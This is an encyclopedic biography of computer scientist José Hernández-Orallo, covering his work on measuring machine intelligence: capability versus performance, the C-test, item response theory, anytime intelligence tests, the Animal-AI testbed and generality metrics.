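# José Hernández-Orallo: a career in measuring machine intelligence, from Valencia to Cambridge

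## Education, posts and machine learning research in Valencia

José Hernández-Orallo is a Spanish computer scientist who studies how to measure what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. He is a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), where he belongs to the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (VRAIN). He is also Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. He has worked on tests of machine intelligence since the late 1990s, alongside more conventional research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. He has published five books and more than two hundred articles and conference papers.

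Developers usually judge an AI system with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare systems. Hernández-Orallo (2016) calls evaluation crucial for the progress of AI and distinguishes this traditional, task-oriented practice from one that measures abilities. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo* (Hernández-Orallo and Steffen), published for a 2024 conference, he says people can trust a machine only if they know where to expect a valid result from it and where not. He worries more about too much trust than too little. For example, someone who had watched the ChatGPT of that time write a proof as a poem did not expect it to fail at adding five numbers, and might already have relied on it for something important.

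### Performance and capability

His favourite illustration is addition. A person who claims to be able to add must also say up to how many digits. Nobody can do all additions, because some numbers are too long to add in a lifetime. One way around this is to fix a collection of additions and report the share that a system gets right. That share is the system's performance, and it depends on the collection as much as on the system.

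Suppose a system adds correctly when the numbers have five digits or fewer and fails on anything longer. It scores 90% on a test where 90 of the 100 sums are that short, and 20% on a test where only 20 are. A user whose sums come in a different mix learns little from either score. The five-digit limit is the system's capability, meaning the level of difficulty up to which one can expect it to succeed, whatever the mix of items. A user who knows this limit can predict whether the system will get a new sum right.

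To find a capability, then, an evaluator has to order the items by difficulty, which is the hard part. In addition problems, the number of digits is only a rough measure of difficulty. Adding 11111 to 22222 is easy for its length because nothing has to be carried. Hernández-Orallo and Steffen discuss how difficulty also varies with the solver. Making a cup of coffee is easy for a person and hard for a machine, while the reverse may be true of complicated integrals. Hernández-Orallo replies that difficulty is much more consistent across solvers within a single task than between tasks. For example, language models and people both fail more often as the numbers to add get longer. He hopes experiments will support a common scale of difficulty for all general systems.

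A limit of five digits helps predict a system's performance only if its failures are concentrated among the harder sums. A system that misses easy sums at random still has an average score, but there is no level of difficulty below which a user can rely on it. Whether failures increase with difficulty varies from one AI system to another and has to be tested by experiment.

Many researchers use "capability" and "performance" interchangeably. Hernández-Orallo is one of the several hundred co-authors of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The BIG-bench paper has "capabilities" in its title, but on his personal web page he complains that it measures only performance.

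### Education and thesis

Hernández-Orallo earned a bachelor's and a master's in computer science at UPV. He completed part of these degrees in France, at the École Nationale Supérieure de l'Électronique et de ses Applications (ENSEA), according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER); Cambridge Advance Online's *Professor José Hernández-Orallo* links the stay to the Erasmus exchange programme. He then took a doctorate in logic and philosophy of science at another university in the city, the Universitat de València, which gave him its extraordinary doctoral prize.

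*Computational measures of information gain and reinforcement in inference processes* (Hernández-Orallo, 2000) is a two-page summary of the thesis, published in the journal *AI Communications*. The thesis concerned measures of two quantities, information gain and reinforcement, in inference processes. An inference process is any way of getting from what one already has to a conclusion, including deducing it from premises and guessing a general rule from examples.

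Information gain is how much the conclusion adds. Deduction poses an old puzzle, because the premises of a valid proof already contain its conclusion, so in the usual logical sense the proof adds nothing, yet mathematicians learn something when they find one. A computational measure can capture this gain because it counts the work of getting from the premises to the conclusion.

Reinforcement is the support that the parts of a theory receive from the evidence they explain. If one rule helps to explain ten observations and another only one, the first receives more support. Hernández-Orallo applied the idea to consilience, the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell's word for the virtue of a theory that brings different kinds of evidence under one explanation. A theorist could satisfy a simple formal definition of unification by inventing a fanciful concept solely to join two unrelated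 theories. Hernández-Orallo therefore traced how support spreads from the evidence through the theory to examine the connection in more detail.

### Posts in Valencia and Cambridge

According to VRAIN (2026), he joined UPV in 1996 and has worked there since. He is now a *catedrático*, the highest rank of Spanish professor, in the Department of Computer Systems and Computation, and does his research within VRAIN. *José Hernández Orallo*, an undated UPV staff biography, also lists him as director of the university's bachelor's degree in data science and as a teacher of courses on databases and information systems.

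His formal connection with Cambridge began with a sabbatical. The Leverhulme Centre (LCFI) profile *José Hernández-Orallo* dates it to the academic year 2017–2018, when he was also a Visiting Fellow of Clare Hall, a Cambridge college. The centre then made him an Associate Fellow.

Biographies give different Cambridge titles for him because his title has changed and old versions still circulate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) listed him as Senior Research Fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for one of its events in 2021, in *Jose Hernandez-Orallo*, and again in 2022, in *José Hernández-Orallo*. By 2026 he was Director of Research at the centre and Research Professor of the university, the titles that CAEPIA, the Spanish artificial intelligence conference, used when he was a plenary speaker. He is also an Associate Fellow of the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, a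 separate Cambridge institute. He keeps his chair in Valencia on partial leave, so colleagues there can still call his time in Cambridge a research stay.

### Inductive programming and data mining

He has done much of his work at UPV with César Ferri and María José Ramírez-Quintana, in a research team called DMIP. One of their long-standing subjects is inductive programming, in which a computer writes a program from examples of what the program should do. For example, a user with a column of names might type "A. Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace" and leave the computer to work out that it should take the first letter of the first word, add a full stop, then copy the second word.

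The difficulty is the number of candidate programs. With a library of 100 functions, there are a million ways to chain three of them together, and many of these chains will fit one example by accident. Identifying the data as names, and keeping only the ten functions most likely to help, leaves a thousand chains. DMIP's *Publications* include several papers from 2016 to 2018 on narrowing the search in this way, by using knowledge of the domain and ranking the functions. The team intended them for data wrangling, the tidying of raw data before analysis. Hernández-Orallo also co-wrote an overview of the field, "Inductive Programming Meets the Real World" (2015), with Sumit Gulwani, Stephen Muggleton and three others. He and his Valencian colleagues later wrote a paper on whether language models can automate data wrangling.

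The trio also shared an interest in data mining, the search for useful patterns in large collections of data. In 2004 they published a Spanish-language textbook on it, *Introducción a la minería de datos*. Companies commonly organise data mining projects using CRISP-DM, a scheme from the late 1990s that runs from understanding the business problem, through preparing data and building a model, to putting the model to use. In "CRISP-DM Twenty Years Later" (2020), Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that the scheme still suits projects with a fixed goal. For exploratory work, where analysts do not yet know what the data will be useful for, they proposed a looser scheme in which each project follows its own trajectory through the possible activities.

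### What a classifier's score has to do with cost

With Ferri and Peter Flach, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, Hernández-Orallo studied a problem close to that of the additions. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, for instance patients into ill and healthy. Many classifiers give each case a score *s* between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the case is positive (here, ill), and the user picks a threshold above which a case counts as positive. Researchers have many metrics for classifiers, which often rank the same classifiers differently. The three asked what each metric implies about the cost of the errors a user will eventually make.

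In this example, a false alarm incurs a loss of 2*c* and a missed positive a loss of 2(1 − *c*), where *c* lies between 0 and 1. At *c* = 0.5 both losses are 1, and at higher values a false alarm is the worse mistake. If the scores are reliable probabilities of illness, calling a patient ill whenever their score *s* exceeds *c* minimizes the expected loss. Under this rule, a healthy patient with score *s* causes a false alarm for every *c* below *s*. If *c* is unknown in advance and all values are equally likely, that patient's average loss is the integral of 2*c* from 0 to *s*, which is *s*². By the same reasoning, an ill patient's average loss is (1 − *s*)². The mean of these squares over all patients is the Brier score, which therefore equals the expected loss under these assumptions.

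In an example with four patients, one classifier gives the two ill patients scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and the two healthy ones 0.4 and 0.1. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.01, and their mean, the expected loss, is 0.085. A less confident classifier gives the ill patients 0.6 and 0.55 and the healthy ones 0.45 and 0.4, and its expected loss is about 0.181, more than double. Both classifiers sort all four patients correctly at a threshold of 0.5, so accuracy at that threshold does not show the difference.

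The result changes if the user sets thresholds in another way. "ROC Curves in Cost Space" (2013), by Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, deals with a user who ignores the size of the scores and relies only on their order, choosing the threshold so that the share of cases classed as negative equals *c*. The relevant metric is then the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If *p* is the proportion of positive cases in a large data set,

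expected cost = 1/3 − *p*(1 − *p*)(2·AUC − 1).

With equal numbers of ill and healthy patients and an AUC of 0.9, this comes to 0.333 − 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.133. Even a perfect ranking, with an AUC of 1, gives a loss of about 0.083, because the rule fixes how many patients to call healthy regardless of how many are healthy. The bold and timid classifiers rank patients equally well, so they are equally good for this user.

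Each metric therefore suits a user who has certain information and acts on it in a certain way, and neither is right in general. "Setting Decision Thresholds when Operating Conditions are Uncertain" (2019), a later paper by the same three researchers, deals with users who have only a rough idea of *c*. But all these quantities are averages over the cases in a data set, so they measure performance. To measure capability, Hernández-Orallo turned to the science of mental testing.

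### Item response theory

Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental abilities with tests, and item response theory is one of its main statistical tools. It places the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions, or items, on one scale. In a common version, the probability that a test taker of ability *θ* answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the probability of success falls as difficulty approaches and passes ability.

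In the addition example, with ability and difficulty measured in digits, a system with an ability of 5 and *a* set at 2 has about a 98% chance of success on a three-digit sum, 88% at four digits, 50% at five, 12% at six and 2% at seven. Success now declines gradually instead of stopping at a clean limit, which is closer to how real systems fail. The system's ability is the difficulty at which it is equally likely to succeed or fail. If *a* were only 0.5, the chance would be 73% at three digits and still 27% at seven, so a user could predict much less from the system's ability.

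Real items seldom have a simple measure of difficulty like digit count, so the theory's parameters are all estimated together from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test taker and a column for each item. An item is difficult if few test takers succeed on it, and it discriminates well if those who succeed mostly do well on the other items.

When item response theory is applied to machine learning, the test takers are classifiers and the items are the individual cases they classify. Hernández-Orallo was working on this by 2015, when he co-wrote a workshop paper on measuring how hard such cases are. "Making sense of item response theory in machine learning" followed in 2016, and then "Item Response Theory in AI" (2019), a longer study in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote both with Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Ricardo Prudêncio and Adolfo Martínez-Usó. Martínez-Plumed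 is the first author of both papers, and the credit for introducing item response theory into machine learning belongs to several people, though UPV gives it to Hernández-Orallo. In 2017 Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed also applied the method to programs that play Atari video games.

The approach reveals patterns that an accuracy figure does not. A case's discrimination can be negative, which means that better classifiers fail on it more often than worse ones. A wrong label in the data has this effect, because a good classifier predicts the true class and is marked wrong. Ability estimates can also differ from accuracy. If two classifiers each get eight cases out of ten right, but one misses two cases that discriminate poorly and the other misses two that discriminate well, the model assigns more ability to the first. When all cases have the same discrimination, *a*, the ability estimate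 depends only on the number of correct answers, so the ranking is the same as by accuracy.

A more serious limitation is that difficulty, estimated this way, depends on which systems took the test. Adding fifty strong classifiers to the table changes the estimates. A new case also can't be given a difficulty until many systems have attempted it. To address this second problem, Hernández-Orallo and three colleagues trained models to predict the difficulty of items in advance in "When AI Difficulty is Easy" (2022). A definition of difficulty based on the task alone would solve the first problem, and he had been pursuing one since the 1990s.

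### Honours

Hernández-Orallo won his first major paper prize in 2016, when "Making sense of item response theory in machine learning", which he co-wrote, received the Best Paper Award at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in The Hague. He was also the sole author of the runner-up, a paper on whether a regularity that the psychologist Charles Spearman found in human test scores means anything for artificial agents.

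His book *The Measure of All Minds* won a PROSE Award from the Association of American Publishers in 2018. He became a Fellow of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) in 2021. In 2022 "Training on the Test Set", written with Wout Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, was runner-up for the Blue Sky award of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a prize for unconventional research ideas. He gave UPV's inaugural lecture in 2023 on natural and artificial intelligence, with the subtitle "from diversity to generality".

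In July 2026, UPV's *European AI Law* (2026) announced Hernández-Orallo's selection for the scientific panel that advises the European Union's AI Office. In November he received the Aritmel prize from the Scientific Society of Computing of Spain and the BBVA Foundation. The Aritmel is one of four awards in its category of Spain's national computing prizes, according to FIB, the Barcelona School of Informatics. He told VRAIN that he took the prize above all as a sign of where he came from and had grown up as a scientist, namely UPV.

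The university held its own research awards on 10 November. VRAIN (2026) reported 44 prizes for 79 people, including three for Hernández-Orallo: the special prize for an outstanding researcher and two for papers in *Nature*, one of which he shared with Martínez-Plumed, Yael Moros-Daval and Behzad Mehrbakhsh. He was in Cambridge and sent his thanks by video.

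## Intelligence tests for machines, with David Dowe

In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo tried to work out the difficulty of a question from the question alone, without the table of answers that item response theory needs. He and Neus Minaya-Collado presented the resulting C-test in 1998, and he developed it further in "Beyond the Turing Test" (2000). The C stands for comprehension, by which he meant finding a pattern that accounts for every part of the evidence. Each question is a series of letters that the test taker has to continue, as in many IQ tests.

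### The difficulty of a letter series

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a string *x* and a computer *U*,

K(*x*) = the smallest length *l*(*p*), in bits, of any program *p* that makes *U* print *x*.

The string 1010101010101010 has low complexity because a short program can print "10" eight times. A string of the same length with no pattern needs a program that spells it out. Switching programming languages changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, since a program can always include a translator. But for a string as short as a test question, this amount can matter a great deal.

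Nobody can compute K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program prints, and some of those run forever without any general way to tell which. The C-test therefore uses a variant by the mathematician Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of the number of steps the program takes:

Kt(*x*) = the smallest value of *l*(*p*) + log₂ time(*p*).

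A ten-bit program that runs for 16 steps scores 10 + log₂ 16 = 14. Any program with a lower score must be shorter than 14 bits and finish in fewer than 2¹⁴ steps, so a search for one must end. Kt can also be read as a measure of difficulty. A solver with no better method could try all programs, giving them more and more time, and would reach this one after roughly 2¹⁰ × 16 = 2¹⁴ steps. Each extra unit of Kt doubles the number of steps.

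*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives some series from the test. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. Every other letter, starting with the first, runs backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x), wrapping around from a to z. The letters in between move forwards two at a time (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. A program for this series has to alternate between two positions in the alphabet, while a program for the first series tracks only one.

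Some series have a short program and still make bad questions. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives the example a, b, b, c, c. If the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is c. If the rule is to write one a and then every other letter twice, the next letter is d. The two rules are about equally long, so the C-test excludes this series. It includes only "unquestionable" series, for which no program of similar length gives a different continuation. The test is based on the assumption that simpler explanations are better, and it doesn't refute the view of many philosophers of induction that there is never a reason to prefer one continuation to another.

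Hernández-Orallo gave the test to a group of people who also took a conventional IQ test. Although the difficulty of each series had been computed without any human answers, people succeeded less often as it rose, and hardly ever on the hardest series. Their scores on the two tests were highly correlated. In 2014 he still called these results preliminary.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, writes the score as a sum over difficulty levels *h*:

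score = Σ *h*ᵉ × (share of correct answers at level *h*).

The exponent *e* sets how much more the harder levels count. With *e* = 0 all levels count equally, and someone who solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it scores exactly 5. In this case the score is a capability, like the five-digit limit in adding numbers.

### David Dowe and the limits of series

David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University in Melbourne, had come to a similar idea independently. In the test Alan Turing described in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to tell which is which. The philosopher John Searle objected that a machine might pass without understanding anything, like someone in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. In 1997 Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek proposed adding problems of inductive inference,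 or compression, to the Turing test. Anyone who finds the rule behind some data can describe the data more briefly, so compressing them well is evidence of understanding them, which a giant table of prepared answers would not provide because it compresses nothing.

Hernández-Orallo wanted to replace the Turing test altogether. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), he recalls wanting a computational measure that was graded instead of pass-or-fail, tested abilities separately, had a clear meaning, and did not use humans as the reference. The C-test covered only one ability, inductive inference. He later outlined companion tests for others, including deduction and analogy, according to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a Spanish-language report on his later tests.

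He had also planned to give the C-test to machines. But in 2003, Pritika Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that scored respectably on several IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explained in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that most IQ questions come in a few formats, such as filling in a missing number or finding an ending that completes two words. The program recognised each question's format and applied a routine written for it. It could do nothing else, and nobody thought it was intelligent.

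The program raised doubts about the C-test too, since all the test's questions share one format. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test measured at most part of intelligence. Continuing a series also requires no planning, because nothing the test taker does affects what comes next. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made this criticism in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), calling the test static. Hernández-Orallo had already suggested an interactive version in 2000, with rewards and penalties after each guess, but he hadn't built it.

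### The anytime intelligence test

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter credit the C-test as the only formal definition of intelligence to have produced a usable test. They propose a broader, interactive definition of intelligence as success across all environments. An environment is anything that gives an agent observations and rewards and accepts its actions. For example, a robot sees a ball in one of three cells and can press one of three buttons. Pressing the matching button earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, so the total can never exceed 1. A robot that always presses the matching button earns 1, while one that always presses the first button is right a third of the time and can expect to earn 1/3.

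The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is the sum of its expected rewards V over every computable environment *μ*, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*).

An environment of complexity 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one of complexity 10 a weight of about 1/1000. The sum has infinitely many terms, each environment goes on forever, and K is uncomputable, so nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent. Taking a random sample of environments and cutting them short doesn't help much. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimated that the sixteen or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less would carry about 95% of the weight, so a brilliant agent that was careless with trivial tasks would do badly. Which environments count as the simplest also depends on the choice of reference computer.

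In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe changed the definition so that it could be administered as a test. They excluded environments that reveal nothing about the agent, such as one that always gives the same reward. At any point, the agent had to have at least two courses of action that would lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. A wrong move could permanently close off some options, but it could never leave the agent where its choices no longer affected its rewards. Rewards also had to be balanced so that an agent acting at random would gain nothing on average.

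The next problem was that a simple program can take centuries to respond. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore replaced K with a version of Kt that adds the logarithm of the environment's longest response time to the length of its program. They also limited the number of interactions.

The last change was to make the test adaptive. It starts with easy environments and short sessions. The environments become more complex after a success and simpler after a failure, and the sessions gradually lengthen. The test is called "anytime" because an examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. Adapting the difficulty also removes the need to decide beforehand how much weight to give simple and complex environments, because each agent spends most of its time near its own limit. In principle, the examiner can use the same procedure for a slow animal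 and a fast program.

### People against Q-learning

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe built prototypes of the test in the anYnt (Anytime Universal Intelligence) project, which ran from September 2009 to December 2011, according to its web page. A Spanish ministry funded it under a scheme that accepted 14 of 98 proposals. The other members were Javier Insa-Cabrera and Sergio España-Cubillo in Valencia and María Victoria Hernández-Lloreda, a specialist in behavioural research methods at the Complutense University of Madrid. The team hoped that science would one day measure apes, humans and machines on a single scale.

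*The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes one of the prototypes, Λone. Its environments are small networks of cells. Two objects, Good and Evil, move through the cells in a regular pattern and leave rewards and penalties behind, and the agent has to work out where to go.

In "Comparing Humans and AI Agents" (2011), the team used such environments to test a small group of people and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action has tended to bring in each situation. Both took the same test, except that the people saw symbols on a screen and the program received plain data.

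The people did no better than Q-learning. Since Q-learning can't hold a conversation or plan a journey, the team took the view that the test was missing something, rather than that these abilities have little to do with intelligence. The experiment used only one algorithm and a small pilot group, so it could not settle what was missing, but the environments were an obvious possible cause. They contained nothing intelligent, whereas people have evolved and grown up among other minds. In 2011 the team proposed a different way to generate environments, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, under which an agent would meet others that had already survived in such surroundings. Experiments on competition and cooperation followed in 2012.

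The press took more interest in the project than these results warranted. The project's web page has a mock "anytime media theorem", according to which the output of an interview is completely independent of the input.

By the end of 2014 Hernández-Orallo had a more basic criticism. With a letter series, the program that generates the series is also the solution, so one number measures the complexity of both. An interactive environment and its solution can differ in complexity. Suppose an environment offers two actions at each step and becomes complicated only after one particular sequence of ten actions. An agent that acts at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever seeing the complicated part. Generating the environment takes a long program, but very simple behaviour may be enough to do well in it.

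In his 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo proposed defining the difficulty of a task by the simplest behaviour that achieves an acceptable result. Researchers had regarded Legg and Hutter's definition as the general form of the C-test. He disagreed because the definition weights tasks by their own complexity, which gives the easy ones the most influence.

### Human IQ tests and universal psychometrics

In 2011 Watson, a program built by IBM, beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* The psychologist Douglas Detterman responded by challenging Watson and other systems to take a battery of human intelligence tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed with Detterman that success at a quiz or at chess is a poor measure of machine intelligence, because these are specific tasks, but they objected to using human intelligence tests instead.

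An IQ test samples a few narrow skills. People who are good at number series are usually good at much else, so a psychologist can infer other abilities from the sample. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2012) point out in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that this inference may not hold outside the human population, and it clearly failed for Sanghi's program. An IQ is also a position within a population whose average is set at 100, and there is no natural population of machines to average over.

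Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda (2014), in *Universal psychometrics*, proposed an alternative to using human tests for machines. They described a common discipline for measuring cognitive abilities in the "machine kingdom", which includes every system that processes information, whether animal, human, artificial or a mixture. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, had already distinguished this discipline from the search for one test that suits every subject. Evaluators can use different tests for different subjects, provided that the tests measure the same ability on the same scale.

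One of its tools reverses the usual graph of item response theory. It shows how one agent does on items of different difficulty, rather than how test takers of different ability do on one item. Suppose one agent solves everything up to level 4 and nothing above, while another solves half the tasks at every level up to 8. The area under both curves is 4, so a single score would not show that the first agent is the safer choice for an easy job and that only the second has any chance at a hard one.

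In his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), Hernández-Orallo makes the case for this programme, bringing together the testing of people, animals and machines. He argues that human ability should be one region of the scale instead of the yardstick for all of it. His 2020 article illustrates the problem with a human yardstick using the video game *Pac-Man*, in which a program scored 999,990 points when the best human score was about 266,330. The program's score was nearly four times as high, but the points in a game are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call the program four times as good as the best person.

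The blog Bayesian Investor described the book as largely a survey of the psychometric literature and essential reading for a rather narrow set of people. Its reviewer came away with a clearer knowledge of intelligence testing but only a slightly better understanding of intelligence. The book influenced François Chollet, whose ARC puzzles started from a definition of intelligence in the same tradition, though the formal theory is not used to make or grade them.

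A universal scale may not exist at all. Hernández-Orallo noted in 2014 that Legg and Hutter's formula can approximate virtually any weighting of tasks, given a suitable choice of reference computer. Two tests that are both called universal could therefore rank the same agents differently. Measuring difficulty by complexity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In 2020 Hernández-Orallo acknowledged that very few people had used such tests, despite the theoretical interest in them.

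### A C-test for language models

In October 2026 he returned to the C-test with *Artificiality's First Exam*, which uses a language model as the reference computer and phrases as the programs it runs. The original reference computer was a minimal machine with no knowledge of the world, so the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro would be a long string of arbitrary letters to it. For a language model, the series is roughly equivalent to the phrase "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy".

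The program is now a phrase that serves as a hint, and its length in bits depends on how probable the model finds it after reading the series. A phrase with a probability of 1/1024 has a length of 10 bits. The measure adds the logarithm of the number of tokens (word pieces) the model writes to reach the answer, just as Kt added the logarithm of running time. If the model can continue a series without a hint, the phrase is empty and has a length of zero, so only the running time counts.

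This means a weak model can be used to set questions for stronger ones. Another model first generates a pattern and produces the series from it, so the answer is known from the start. The reference model only has to reach that answer when given a hint, which is much easier than finding the pattern. Hernández-Orallo generated 151 series this way, and 107 gave consistent results. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference, 71 of these were unquestionable and 51 passed the final check.

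He gave them to twelve language models. Difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79, where −1 would mean that success always fell as difficulty rose. The best of the twelve, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an even chance of success at about 160 bits, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 87. The hardest question was 380 bits, so the test could measure models stronger than today's, though few of its questions are that hard. Levin's running time added almost nothing to the prediction, since the correlation without it was −0.78.

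Hernández-Orallo gave up part of his original aim in the new test. In 2000 he wanted a measure with no human reference, but he now uses models trained on human language. He accepts this in exchange for a scale that is meaningful to people, and lists the test's English and largely Western content among its limitations. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that is also based on complexity but is meant to be independent of human knowledge. Hernández-Orallo objects that that test consists mostly of fixed binary strings and does not rule out rival continuations.

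His own scale still depends on the reference model. When he replaced Qwen3-14B with a smaller model from the same family, only 32 questions passed the final check, and many of those that both models could solve were rated harder.

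## Studies with Cambridge and the European Commission

During his 2017–2018 visit to the Leverhulme Centre, Hernández-Orallo joined its Kinds of Intelligence project, led by the philosopher of science Marta Halina. In a University of Cambridge interview from that period, he said that defining intelligence without a way to measure it is like defining electricity without a way to show it. He also expected universal tests to be useful in the job market, where they could measure what a job requires whether a person or a machine does it. Over the next few years, he worked on tests with colleagues in Cambridge and studied jobs with the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service.

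### Animal experiments for machines

One of his main collaborators in Cambridge was the psychologist Lucy Cheke. She works in comparative cognition, which compares the minds of different species, and has run experiments with jays and with children. Because researchers can't explain a task to an animal, they put food in an apparatus designed so that the animal needs a particular ability to reach the food.

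The researchers also have to rule out other ways of reaching the food. An animal might get through a maze by following a scent trail, so they remove the scent. It might have learned a series of movements that happens to work, so they test the same ability in several setups and often count only the first attempt. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with AI research, where developers can often train a system on many rounds of the same task that the test uses. The system may then find a shortcut that lets it score well without having the ability being tested.

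Matthew Crosby of Imperial College London led the development of Animal-AI, a simulated arena for such experiments. Cheke, Halina and Hernández-Orallo worked on it with him. The agent is a ball in a square arena 40 times as wide as itself. It receives a camera image and can move forwards or backwards and turn. Yellow and green food both add to its reward, and green food also ends the test.

The team rebuilt many classic experiments with a few simple objects. In tests of delayed gratification, for example, apes have to leave a bowl of food alone while an experimenter slowly adds more. In the arena, green food is within easy reach while yellow food rolls slowly towards the agent. An agent that takes the green food at once ends the test and loses the yellow. In other experiments, a person stops the animal after it has chosen one of two options. The arena has no experimenter, so the agent starts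 on a platform it can leave but not climb back onto.

The Animal-AI Olympics opened in June 2019 with over $30,000 in prizes. About 60 teams had four months to train an agent. Most used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error. The teams could build any practice arenas but had little information about the 900 hidden tests, which consisted of three variants each of 300 tasks in 12 categories.

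Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent named Trrrrr. During training, he gave it a small reward for moving upwards, so it learned to look for ramps. The organisers compared the entrants with a simple hand-coded program that moved towards the colours of food and away from the colours of penalties. The scores below are the percentages of tests passed in six of the categories. The best scores come from entrants that beat the simple program overall.

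| Type of task | Simple program | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two rewards in a Y-shaped maze | 72.5 | 88.4 |
| Going around a barrier to reach food | 0.0 | 31.1 |
| Finding food held up or moved by other objects | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Working out where food must be by elimination | 0.0 | 25.9 |
| Remembering food that has gone out of sight | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Using objects as tools | 0.8 | 9.5 |

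Chicks only a few days old can keep track of an object that has gone out of sight, but the best agent failed three quarters of the tests of this ability. An agent could, however, fail a test without lacking the ability it was meant to measure. In the tests with supported or falling food, the entrants scored lower on average than the simple program, and many agents did not recognise food in the upper half of their view, probably because they had trained with food on the ground.

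### The testbed after the competition

The organisers published the tests after the competition, so later agents could train on them. Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10 played 40 of the tasks and did significantly better than the best entrants. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) report in *The Animal-AI Environment* that the top two agents beat the children only at simple food retrieval. They also trained Dreamer-v3, a newer algorithm that had done very well in *Minecraft*. It would have come 25th in the competition, though it trained for 25 million steps and the winner trained for 70 million.

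Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the children's 40 tasks to three language models that can read images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models wrote short commands such as "turn 45 degrees". They passed some of the easiest tests and few of the others, and did worse than the children at every level. They received only one image after each set of commands and often narrowly missed the food, so the scores reflect trouble with steering as well as with understanding. These models are more than two years old, and their scores don't show how well the models of 2026 would do.

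Researchers still use and extend the testbed. Its library now includes more than 12,000 tasks on hidden objects alone. The current version of the Animal-AI software supports several agents in one arena and has a prototype connection for language models. Another group built a successor, *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), in which the agent has limbs.

### Separating generality from capability

Crosby and colleagues also compared how general the entrants were. They considered one agent more general than another with the same average score if its scores varied less between categories. Only the top two, Trrrrr and ironbar, fell on the general side of their dividing line. This kind of comparison depends on how the designers group the tests and how hard each group is.

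*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two agents that each take six tasks of four questions. The first agent gets two questions right on three of the tasks and three right on the others. The second gets every question right on three tasks, three right on a fourth, and none right on the last two. Both average 0.625. The first agent appears more general because its scores vary less between tasks, with a variance of 0.016 against 0.203.

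Taking the difficulty of the questions into account reverses this judgement. The second agent reliably answers the easy questions and fails on harder ones, while the first fails at every level of difficulty because it neglects one kind of question altogether. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors, who included Cheke, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, therefore call an agent fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty.

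If *ψ*(*h*) is the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that an agent solves, its capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

A second integral gives more weight to successes at high difficulty:

M = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

The spread of the agent's successes is then S = √(2M − Ψ²), and its generality is 1/S.

This distinguishes an agent that solves everything up to level 4 from one that solves half the tasks at every level up to 8, though both have a capability of 4. The first has an M of 8, so its spread is √(16 − 16) = 0 and its generality is infinite. The second has an M of 16, so its spread is √(32 − 16) = 4 and its generality is 1/4. A third agent that solves only the tasks between levels 4 and 8 also has a capability of 4, but its spread is about 5.7, the largest possible on this range. On a normalised version of the measure, the three agents score 1, 0 and −1.

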